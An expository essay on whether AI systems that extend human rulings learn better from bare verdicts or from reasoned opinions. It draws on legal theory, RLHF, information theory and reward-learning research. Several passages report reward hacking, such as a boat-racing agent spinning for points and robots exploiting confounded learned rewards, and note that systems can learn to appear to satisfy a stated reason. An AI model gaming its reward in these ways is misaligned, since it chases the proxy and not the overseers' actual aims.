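# Reasoned opinions and bare verdicts as guides for AI systems that extend human judgment

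## Rulings, verdicts and reasons

A ruling is a human decision on a particular case that people intend as a guide to later cases. Courts have issued rulings for centuries, and a judge who decides a hard case usually publishes an opinion giving the reasons. Companies that build AI systems collect far more human decisions, mostly without reasons. For example, a worker reads two answers from a chatbot and clicks on the better one. Judges and workers cannot decide every later case themselves. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, have not settled whether an AI system that decides those cases does better with the earlier outcomes alone or with the reasons as well.

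Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a trained model to a judge, since each draws on patterns in past decisions to settle a new case. In his simplified picture of judging, a judge also gives reasons for her decision, and later judges use those reasons when they treat her case as a precedent, a past decision that guides or binds later ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies law to alignment, lists other benefits of giving reasons. Doing so makes decisions easier to oversee and partly compensates for the public's inability to watch officials in real time. Reasons could have these benefits even if they were useless as guidance for the next decision.

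### Why rulings and not a fixed objective

The textbook way to direct a machine is to give it an objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a value to every action in every situation. If this function were always right, no one would need to rule on individual cases.

Drawing on the economics of contracts, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that no designer should expect to write a complete reward function. A contract for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance. Working out the right response to each one takes effort, and some circumstances are too hard to describe or verify for a court to enforce a term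 about them. Designers of reward functions face the same limits, so their errors are, in the paper's words, "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) restates the problem for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and adds that human values are hard to translate into a reward function.

Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill it when a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this among the parallels with AI, and a human ruling on a novel case fills a similar gap for an AI system.

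Caputo reaches a similar conclusion through the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that anyone who tries to regulate the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The second is deeper. Whoever wrote "no vehicles in the park" before electric scooters existed had no view about them that better drafting could have expressed, so someone has to look at the scooter and decide whether the rule covers it.

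Written principles are the obvious alternative to rulings, and even a very general one can work well. Caputo describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. That model detected harmful content better than one trained on human feedback. The researchers also found that more specific principles steered a model better, and they conceded that a very general principle leaves its interpretation to the AI system. Someone therefore still has to decide what the principles require in hard cases.

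### Few rulings, many cases

Careful human attention is scarce. If twenty yes-or-no facts might matter to a type of request, they combine into more than a million possible cases, and no panel will rule on more than a small fraction of them.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much work it can take to gather expert judgments on even a few dozen starting questions in one field. It proposed a store of human judgments that AI systems could consult as precedents, and tried out the early steps on legal advice. It started from 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy. In six online workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of AI reply would be appropriate and what their answer depended on, such as whether minors play the game or whether the company operates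 in a state with a privacy law. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could then write variations on each question by changing the factors the experts had named, for members of the public to judge.

Any such store is useful only if the AI system can use the cases in it to decide new ones. Here, extension means deciding a new case based on past rulings.

Past verdicts can guide new decisions even without reasons. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a procedure that retrieves past cases similar to a new one in wording and meaning, asks a person or a language model which of them are good precedents, and derives the decision from the outcomes of those. The paper tests this on keep-or-remove decisions about Reddit comments and on toxicity ratings of social media posts, for five groups of people. In four of the groups, decisions based on precedents were more accurate than decisions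 based on written guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. The gains were statistically significant only when the chosen precedents bound the final decision.

Chen and Zhang's result favours outcomes over rules, but it doesn't test whether outcomes work better with reasons, because no condition included reasons. They left reasons out partly because writing a full argument for each case takes a lot of labour, and they asked their deciders only whether a past case was a good precedent, not why. The person or model that picked the precedents still had to judge which likenesses mattered. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any case is like and unlike any other in infinitely many ways, so a comparison depends on which likenesses count.

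### The father's letters

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A man has died, and his daughter asks the AI agent that manages his email account to release his letters. Four facts may bear on her request. Each is a factor, meaning a fact that counts for one outcome or the other.

| Factor | Fact | Counts for |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | She is his next of kin | Release |
| f2 | She needs the letters to settle the estate | Release |
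| g1 | He marked them private | Refusal |
| g2 | They expose a living third party | Refusal |

The agent has no instruction that settles the matter, so it passes the request to a panel of people. In the case before the panel f1, g1 and g2 hold, and f2 does not. The panel refuses. It can hand that ruling to the agent in either of two forms:

- "Refuse."
- "Refuse. They expose a living third party."

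The first form is a bare verdict, a ruling that gives only the outcome. The second is a reasoned opinion, which also gives the grounds for the outcome. A preference label is a bare verdict that compares options. If the agent had drafted one reply declining the request and another with the letters attached, and the panel had picked the refusal as better without giving reasons, that choice would be a preference label.

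The panel's stated reason is the ground it gives, g2. Its operative reason is the feature of the case that led the panel to its decision, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The two may differ because people can misreport why they decided as they did. For example, the father's mark may have decided the case for most of the panel, and the panel may have cited the third party because it was easier to put into words.

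### Faithful extension

The panel wants faithful extension from the agent, meaning decisions in new cases that the panel would endorse if it considered those cases carefully. Two other goals are similar but easier to meet.

The first way to judge a policy is by whether it matches past outcomes. Suppose the panel's record consists of one refusal, and the agent adopts the policy of refusing every request for a dead person's letters. That policy agrees perfectly with the record. Next month another daughter asks for letters that her father never marked private and that expose nobody. The policy refuses her, though the panel would almost certainly grant the request. A longer record would rule out this particular policy, but agreement with past outcomes would still test a policy only on the cases in the record.

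An agent that obeys the stated reason can go wrong in other ways. Suppose the letters in a new case expose a living third party, but she has written to say that she wants the daughter to have them. The words of the opinion still apply, so an agent that follows them to the letter refuses, although the panel would probably think that the exposure now mattered much less. Or suppose that no third party appears in the letters, that the father marked them private, and that the daughter needs them for the estate (f1, f2 and g1). An agent that treats the absence of the stated reason as permission will release the letters. The opinion alone does not show whether the panel would agree, because the panel has never weighed the father's mark against the needs of the estate.

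The definition awkwardly refers to a judgment that people have not yet made, so the only direct check is to put new cases to the rulers, get their considered decisions, and compare these with what the agent chose. The words "with care" matter because a tired panelist's quick click is evidence of that person's considered view but may not match it. Panelists may disagree even after careful thought, and then there may be no single decision to be faithful to.

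Faithful extension also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an agent that faithfully extends the rulings of a panel with bad values will spread those values. A similar worry applies to ordinary AI training, where the preferences of hired annotators shape a system that millions of people use. Caputo describes this worry with a phrase from Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, "the tyranny of the crowdworker".

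### How preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for turning bare verdicts into behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores the language model's outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

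The second step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each output a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A, the reply that declines the daughter's request, scores 2 and B, the reply with the letters attached, scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

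Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable under this formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Here the panel chose A, and the penalty is 0.31. If it had chosen B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the penalty would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores strongly in the other direction. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as 2 and 1. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

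The panel contributes only one number to this calculation. In the coding that *RENEW* (2026) describes, it is 0 if the first option is better, 1 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie. It does not record anything about the third party. The two replies differ in many respects besides the one that mattered (one may be longer, or warmer, or mention the father's mark), and training can attribute the panel's choice to any of them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) identifies the same problem in comparisons generally, since each one holds so little information that many explanations fit the choice. A confound is a feature that accompanies the operative reason in past cases but plays no part in the decision. If the panel's preferred replies all happen to open with condolences, the condolences are a confound.

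*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure and from ambiguous instructions, and that their labels sometimes reward confident but wrong answers.

### Goodhart's law

A reward model is a measurable proxy for what people want, and the two can differ. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen to proxies when they are optimized. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

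The standard example in AI is a boat-racing video game. OpenAI trained a system to play it and used the game's points as the reward, which looked like a sensible measure of racing well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how the system scored highly by spinning in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

With a reward model, the decline is more gradual. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that high scores go along with real quality early in training, but that harder optimization then favours outputs that raise the score while quality falls. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says developers therefore have to restrain the optimization.

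In the case of the letters, an agent strongly optimized against a reward model that favors condolences would write ever more tender replies, but their tenderness would have no bearing on whether the agent protected the person the letters expose. If the panel had also given its reason, training could have targeted the exposure directly, although a system can also learn to appear to satisfy a stated reason without actually doing so.

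## How much a verdict and a reason each tell a learner

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes, in units called bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A bare verdict between two options therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the learner could half guess the outcome. If the learner gives one outcome the probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

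$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The reward model in the last section gave 0.73 to the reply that declined the daughter's request, so the panel's choice was worth about 0.84 bits. Had the model given it 0.95, the choice would have been worth 0.29. (A label that allows ties has three values and can carry up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.)

A reason identifies which feature decided the case. If *m* features are equally likely to have done so, naming the right one adds log₂ *m* bits to the verdict. If the learner already suspected some features more than others, it adds less on average. In the case of the letters, only two facts counted for refusal, the father's mark and the exposed third party. The verdict "refuse" does not show which of them decided the case. If only one did, and both were equally likely, the panel's reason adds one bit.

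Without that assumption, the outcome could depend on any combination of the four factors, which gives 16 kinds of case and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible policies. A learner with no other knowledge would need a verdict on each of the 16 kinds, and a reason naming one factor wouldn't settle the policy either. Extending a few rulings to new cases always requires some assumption about the form of the policy, whether or not the rulings come with reasons.

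### Sixteen candidate features

Suppose that 16 features of a request might matter, and that the panel refuses exactly those requests that have one particular feature. A learner that can compose its own test cases numbers the features from 0 to 15 and writes each number as four binary digits. Its first test request contains the eight features whose first digit is 1, its second contains the eight whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the panel answers refuse, allow, refuse, refuse, the digits are 1011 and the decisive feature is number 11. Three verdicts would not be enough to distinguish all 16 features, because they can form only eight patterns. With the accurate reason "because of feature 11", the learner could identify the feature from a single refusal.

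Replacing four clicks with one sentence is only a small advantage for reasons. The advantage also grows slowly, since twenty well-chosen verdicts are enough even with a million candidates. If a click costs much less than a written sentence, verdicts could easily be better value.

When the learner cannot choose its cases, features that occur together can keep it from identifying the right one. Random variation alone does little harm. If each feature is present in half of all requests, independently of the others, each verdict eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, and after ten verdicts the learner can expect about 0.015 of the 15 wrong ones to remain. But suppose feature 6 is present in every request that has feature 11 and absent from every other. Then any verdict that fits feature 11 also fits feature 6, so no number of verdicts can distinguish them. The learner stays one bit short,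 and an accurate reason supplies that bit. If the two features differ in one request out of a hundred, the learner waits a hundred cases on average for a verdict that tells them apart.

A learner that can compose a request with feature 11 and without feature 6 needs only one verdict to settle the question. The variations on legal questions that Feng and colleagues had in mind would separate factors in this way, but only factors that experts had already named, since nobody can deliberately separate confounded factors without first thinking of the confound. So reasons matter most where the learner cannot choose its cases, as when a court waits for a dispute or a system learns from a log of old decisions.

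### Causal confusion in reward learning

Causal confusion occurs when a model comes to depend on a confound in its training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* illustrates it with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large box. A reward model that scores boxes by redness fits all the labels. If the choice is later between a small red box and a large blue one, the model may favour the small one.

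Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a reward function that they treated as the true one. They produced movements of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of movements. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning to train one robot on the learned reward for a million steps and, for comparison, a second robot on the true reward. They averaged the results over three runs.

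| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward ranked unseen pairs almost perfectly, but robots trained on it behaved badly. The reaching arm folded up and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, most training movements approached the mouth from the front, and the network came to rely on the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. A weak optimizer cannot explain these failures, because the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good in all three tasks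 (45.0 against 3.4 for reaching). Accuracy on unseen pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs contained the same accidental correlations as the training pairs.

When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, the reaching arm improved greatly. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was distance, which does matter to the task. Label noise, such as flipping one label in ten at random, made the robots much worse, though accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Hiding the food from the reward model cut success at feeding from 97.3% to 4.0%. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food fell off on the way.

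Not all of these cases involve confounding as strict as that of features 6 and 11. In the reaching task, removing the irrelevant inputs slightly raised accuracy on unseen pairs, so the labels did contain some evidence against those inputs. Learning to scratch failed even with clean labels, more data and no irrelevant inputs. It improved greatly once the network received a ready-made input recording whether the robot had scratched, the kind of high-level feature a person would mention when giving a reason. Tien and colleagues suggested asking people which features are causal and which are spurious, and choosing the comparisons more actively.

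These were small networks learning from synthetic preferences, and the paper is now the standard early evidence for a problem that later work assumes exists. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and studies it where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data. It also describes a related problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and agents could confuse running right with getting the coin. The 2026 work with the red and blue boxes starts from Tien and colleagues' findings and adds a short written reason to each comparison.

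### Feedback that names a difference

In the 16-feature case, the reason named the decisive feature. People often find it easier to say how one case differs from another than to name the decisive feature, and Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues built a learning protocol on such comparisons in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018). The learner answers each new case and justifies its answer by citing an earlier case with the same answer. The teacher stays silent unless the answer is wrong, in which case the teacher gives the correct one and names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the cited one. In the paper's example, the learner meets a seahorse and answers that it is a mammal, like the horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike the horse, it lives in water.

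Living in water only has to separate the group of fish that includes the seahorse from the group of mammals that includes the horse. It does not separate all fish from all mammals, since some mammals live in water too. The theory assumes that the cases fall into *m* such groups, that all cases in a group have the same label, and that for any two groups with different labels some single feature separates them. The learner doesn't know the groups in advance.

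A run on a data set of 101 animals, with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes, shows how the learner uses the replies. A program played the teacher and picked a distinguishing feature at random. The first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default answer. The learner then called a worm an amphibian, like the frog, and the teacher replied that it was "other" because it had no backbone. The learner wrote its first rule, that animals with no backbone are "other". It later used this rule to classify a termite as "other", like the worm, and the teacher replied that the termite was an insect and had six legs. The learner narrowed the rule to animals with no backbone and without six legs. It made 14 mistakes before its rules classified every animal correctly.

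The guarantee follows from counting conditions. Every mistake adds exactly one condition, either by starting a new rule or by narrowing an old one. The list never holds two rules for the same group, so it has at most *m* rules. Each condition that narrows a rule excludes at least one whole group, so no rule has more than *m* conditions. The learner therefore makes at most *m*² mistakes, however many features there are, even infinitely many. The animal run ended with eight rules and the default, which suggests nine groups and a limit of 81 mistakes.

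Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that an unlucky order of cases can force their method into at least (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 mistakes, and Dasgupta and Sabato later proved that the worst-case number grows with the square of *m* for any method. If the teacher keeps reusing the same *k* features, the maximum falls to *km*. Reasons of this kind therefore remove the dependence on the number of features that might matter, but a learner can still make many mistakes when a domain has many groups (up to 10,000 for a hundred groups).

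In an extreme version of the 16-feature case, a single reason can spare a learner an unlimited number of mistakes. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, consider infinitely many features, one of which determines the label. The learner starts with two known cases, one with every feature absent and label 0, the other with every feature present and label 1. It answers 0 each time, citing the first case, until it makes a mistake. The teacher must then name a feature that the new case has and the cited case lacks, and in this set-up the teacher always names the decisive one. The learner never errs again. A learner that receives only labels can go on making mistakes forever if an adversary picks the cases, because infinitely many features always fit the labels so far, and the next case can have some of those features and lack others,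 so either label is still possible.

NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) include the complaint that the method seems "to shift the entire effort of producing a discriminative model to the user". This is fair for the animal run, where the teacher supplied all 14 conditions in the final rules. But the teacher never has to write the rules or even know them as a list. It only has to name one difference each time the learner makes a mistake, and the theory puts an upper limit on the number of mistakes.

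### Teachers who make mistakes

The original guarantee required a teacher who always follows the protocol. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allowed up to *k* exceptions, where the teacher's label differs from the group's or the named feature misleads. Some exceptions are errors and others are awkward cases such as the platypus. If the learner treats every exception as correct and adds groups to fit it, a single exception can require more groups than there are features, so with unlimited features the guarantee becomes meaningless.

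Their method waits. It narrows a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature against it more than *s* times, where *s* is the largest number of exceptions that could agree on that feature by accident. It also deletes rules that grow longer than a sound rule could. The number of mistakes is then at most

$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

With ten groups and five exceptions, the ceiling is 375 mistakes if no misleading feature appears in more than one exception (*s* = 1), and 915 if all five might share one (*s* = 5). Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the waiting was unnecessary. A method that acts on each reply at once and deletes any rule that reaches *m* conditions makes at most *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk* mistakes, which is 140 here.

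Faulty reasons can still lead to more mistakes than faulty labels. Bar Oz and colleagues studied problems in which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes when the teacher is faultless. With *k* faulty rounds, a simple method makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes on any such problem, and for some of these problems no method can guarantee fewer than (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2. Each further fault can therefore add roughly *d* mistakes. With labels alone, the best methods make close to one extra mistake per wrong label when there are many wrong labels. The result for reasons is a worst case, which uses a cryptographic technique to make the teacher's features useless until the learner has collected *d* of them, so it reveals little about the effect of ordinary errors. Sabato's bound for the animal-style problems is much less severe.

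### Remarks that only the training cases have

In these protocols, the learner can check the named feature in every later case. Many of a teacher's comments on an example, however, concern things the learner will not see in new cases. *A New Learning Paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) uses the term "privileged information" for what the teacher supplies only with the training examples.

Their method extends the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. When no boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the classifier assigns each example a slack, a measure of how badly it violates the boundary. It must estimate the boundary and all *n* slacks from *n* labels, and its error approaches that of the best boundary at a rate of about 1/√*n*. If the slacks were known, the rate would be 1/*n*. Leaving constants aside, coming within one percentage point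 of the best boundary's error takes about 10,000 labels without the slacks and 100 with them. A real teacher doesn't supply exact slacks, so the method estimates them from the teacher's remarks, and the faster rate holds only to the extent that those estimates are good.

In one experiment, classifiers learned to tell handwritten fives from eights in images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. A literature scholar had written a poetic description of each training image. The classifier trained with these descriptions made fewer errors on new images, which had no descriptions, than one trained on the images alone. Likewise, a reason for a ruling can be useful without naming any feature of the case. If the panel remarks that it nearly granted the daughter's request, the agent learns that the case lies close to the boundary.

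### Telling and showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people teach better with words than by demonstration, using an online game played by 416 participants in pairs. The learner controlled a figure that collected objects worth plus or minus one point, but only the teacher could see their values. An object's value depended on up to three features (colour, shape, and whether it was solid or hollow), which make eight kinds of object. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent written messages and others replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learners stated the value of each kind of object.

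Learners who received messages did better than learners who watched. At average difficulty, their odds of a correct answer were about twice as high, based on the reported regression coefficient of 0.38. The advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched were also more likely to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, though the evidence for that difference was weak (*p* = 0.045). The reward model had a similar problem with scratching, where it used a few convenient variables in place of a rule that involved many.

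A second experiment, with 568 participants, tested why words helped. Half of the teachers saw only where the valuable objects were, not their colour, shape or fill, so they could write "top left the top 2 are negative" but not "solid pink shapes". Their messages became far less useful, and even for the simplest rules their learners scored below those who watched a replay. Replays worked about as well as before, since in three quarters of them the teacher collected the most points available, which takes no knowledge of the features. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had already reported that differences in perception between teacher and learner harm demonstration less than explanation.

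The experiments used artificial yes-or-no rules and one-way messages, so a learner could not ask what a word meant. A replay also gives more information than a bare verdict because it shows several well-chosen objects at once. The second experiment may matter more than the first for hard rulings. A reason conveys a feature only if both sides can pick it out. The reward model of Tien and colleagues had no information about the food in its inputs, so telling it that a movement was bad because the food fell would have achieved little. Similarly, "they expose a living third party" helps the agent only if it can tell from the letters that the person in them is still alive.

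## Why a stated reason reaches beyond its case

In the learning protocols above, a named feature helped in later cases because the teacher's rule never changed. The panel has no such fixed rule. It refused one daughter because her father's letters exposed a living third party, and it is not yet clear why that should affect the next family. The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons" and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He argues that a reason is more general than the outcome it supports, that whoever gives it provisionally commits to the other outcomes it implies, and that other people may therefore rely on it.

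### Reasons are broader than rulings

If a man explains that he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, his listeners will assume that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. Schauer finds that judicial opinions work the same way. In *Knight v. Kaiser Co.*, a boy had suffocated under a sand pile, and his parent wanted the California Supreme Court to treat the pile as an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that landowners must guard because it draws children. The court refused, and its explanation concerned sand piles in general, so it applied to every other sand pile too.

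A ruling reaches further still when judges also give a reason for their reason. In *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because it objected to all such bans, and it objected to them because they restricted privacy. Lawyers could then invoke privacy in disputes that weren't about contraception, most obviously in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*.

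In the case of the letters, the bare verdict "refuse" settles one of the sixteen kinds of request that the four factors allow. The stated reason, "They expose a living third party", applies to all eight kinds in which g2 holds. The panel could have chosen a narrower reason, such as "They expose his former nurse", which would apply to hardly any other family, or a broader one, such as "They would invade someone's privacy", which might cover the dead as well as the living. Schauer claims only that a reason is almost always broader than the result it supports. A panel could invent a ground that fits only one daughter, but few people would accept it as a reason.

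### Provisional commitment

Suppose a woman tells a friend that she gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, and the friend asks her to support another charity that does the same. She may decline, perhaps because the charities differ in some other way or because she has run out of money. But she owes her friend an explanation, which she wouldn't if she had never given a reason for the first gift. Schauer thinks a court that gives a reason is in the same position, and should follow that reason in later cases that it covers unless the court can point to a relevant difference.

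Courts do not always keep the commitment they make by giving a reason. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements that kept Black buyers out of white neighbourhoods. The Constitution restrains the state, not private citizens, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's act whenever a court enforces it. Applied literally, this reasoning would have barred courts from enforcing racist wills, or from convicting protesters of trespass when a shop owner ejected them because of their race. The Court was unwilling to go that far, and in later cases on such matters it avoided mentioning *Shelley* or its reasoning. Schauer contrasts this with *New York v. United States* (1992), in which Justice O'Connor wrote that the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory programme. In 2009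 he saw no sign that the Court was retreating from that reason. Lawyers call decisions of the *Shelley* type "unprincipled", so they evidently recognize the commitment even when judges break it. But an agent trying to predict a panel needs the panel to keep the commitment most of the time.

Suppose the next request concerns letters that expose a living person, and the daughter needs them to settle the estate. The panel is provisionally committed to refusing. If it releases the letters, it should explain that the estate's needs made the difference, so that the agent learns from the decision. Until the panel rules, the agent can start from refusal and treat the estate's needs as something the panel has not weighed. The formal models of precedent in the next section address how much an opposing factor must add before it displaces an earlier reason.

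The information-theoretic account covered only one use of a stated reason, which is that it identifies the feature that decided the case. If the panel also holds itself to what it wrote, its future decisions become easier to predict, even if some other feature decided the first case. This only works when the same people, or successors who accept their opinions, decide again and know what the earlier opinion contained. A crowdworker who types "B is more polite" beside a label may never see a case in which that reason would count against her own preference, and nobody holds her to it.

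### Reliance and its price

Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since it is wrong to lead someone to rely on a statement and then go back on it. After the panel's opinion, the woman in the letters can reasonably expect the agent to protect her if another relative asks for them. With a bare refusal she could expect much less, because the panel might have refused only because of the father's mark, and his letters to someone else might not have one. In court, a lawyer can argue that an earlier judge's words were dicta, remarks that the outcome did not require, but the lawyer has to explain why they should not count, while the opponent only has to quote them.

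A court that gives a broad reason loses flexibility because it commits itself in cases whose details it cannot yet imagine, a difficulty that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also found in reward functions. Schauer therefore doesn't think every decision should come with reasons. Trial judges answer objections with "sustained" or "overruled" because explaining each ruling would stall the trial, and a court that offers only a narrow ground may be careful about the future. The panel also has to choose between narrow and broad grounds. "They expose his former nurse" is safe but teaches the agent little, whereas a ground about privacy in general would guide thousands of decisions, some of which the panel would regret.

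### Arthur Goodhart's material facts

In 1930 the jurist Arthur Goodhart argued that lawyers should look for the principle of a case in its outcome and the facts the judge treated as material, rather than in the judge's stated reasons. Judges often give bad reasons for decisions that remain good precedents.

His treatment of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, shows how the method works. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They carelessly failed to block some old mine shafts, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held the owner liable and treated the contractors' carelessness as immaterial, so the case makes an owner liable for escaping water even if nobody was careless. If they had treated the carelessness as material, the case would establish only the far narrower principle that an owner is liable for careless contractors.

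There are good reasons to distrust a judge's own statement of the rule. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four: an opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or several appeal judges may offer unrelated rules.

Yet Goodhart's method depends on knowing which facts the judge treated as material, and the best evidence for that is usually the opinion. For a case with no opinion, Goodhart would count every fact in the record as material unless it was immaterial on its face, which produces a very narrow principle. An agent using this method could apply the panel's bare refusal only to the kind of request that the panel decided. If the panel had added "whether or not he marked them private", the father's mark would be immaterial and the ruling would cover two kinds of request. Lücke, who considers Goodhart's theory the best account of precedent yet proposed,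 argues that "material" is ambiguous. He thinks it should mean important for justifying the decision, and on that reading nobody can list the material facts without some view of the justification.

Goodhart's objection does succeed against adopting a stated reason as true, but a poor argument can still correctly indicate which feature of the case counted. Suppose the panel had written that privacy law forbids releasing letters about living people, and no such law exists. An agent that adopted the legal claim would spread a mistake. It could instead discard the claim and keep the fact that the panel had treated as decisive, the exposure of a living person.

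### Reasons that change sides

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy disputes the inference that a reason in one case must also be a reason in the next. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if it turns out that you stole it from the library, my having borrowed it from you is no reason to give it back to you. Dancy holds that reasons in general depend on context in this way, so a consideration that favours an act in one case may be neutral or count against it in another. This view, called holism about reasons, supports moral particularism, the position that ethics has no true, exceptionless principles. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, summarizes the particularists' case as the claim that no finite statement can capture when a feature gives rise to a reason for or against an act.

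Suppose the letters reveal that the father had another daughter, who has been looking for her family and hopes the letters will lead her sister to her. Releasing them would still expose a living third party, but that exposure is now a reason to release them. An agent that had learned "exposure counts against release" as a fixed rule would wrongly treat it as a reason to withhold them.

The usual reply is that a reason supports its conclusion by default, so the conclusion stands until something defeats it. Anyone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) develops a nonmonotonic logic in which one default can switch off another. Likewise, borrowing the book supports returning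 it by default, and the theft cancels that support. Schauer's commitment was provisional from the start, so holism does not refute it. Naming an exception when giving a ruling can even strengthen the default. Holton explains the proverb "the exception proves the rule" in this way, since excepting some cases establishes the rule in the others. A panel that wrote "unless she has consented" would confirm that exposure normally counts against release.

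An agent that relies on defaults must still notice when a case is abnormal, and the particularist can fairly reply that nobody will ever finish listing the abnormal cases. How much this matters depends on how often a reason that usually favors an action counts against it, or the reverse. Defaults work well if this happens with a typical reason in one case out of a thousand, but they are nearly useless if it happens in one out of three. The claim that a reason can reverse in this way is compatible with either rate. An agent that refuses a new request because it resembles an old one also assumes that the shared facts still count the same way, so bare verdicts have the same problem.

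### Agreement without shared grounds

Cass Sunstein's objection to asking for reasons is that people who disagree about justice or religion can often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and he thinks a society of people with different values depends on such agreements. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) contrasts this idea with Hart's view that cases fill in the meaning of general rules. Sunstein instead treats the decided cases as the core of the law and thinks that announcing general principles risks suppressing minority views.

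Three panelists might all refuse the daughter, Ana because of the father's mark, Ben because of the third party, and Chloe because the estate doesn't need the letters. If the panel must publish one reason, they may start arguing and lose their agreement. Or they may settle on a phrase such as "the dignity of the dead", which was not the reason for any of their votes, and the agent will apply that phrase to new families.

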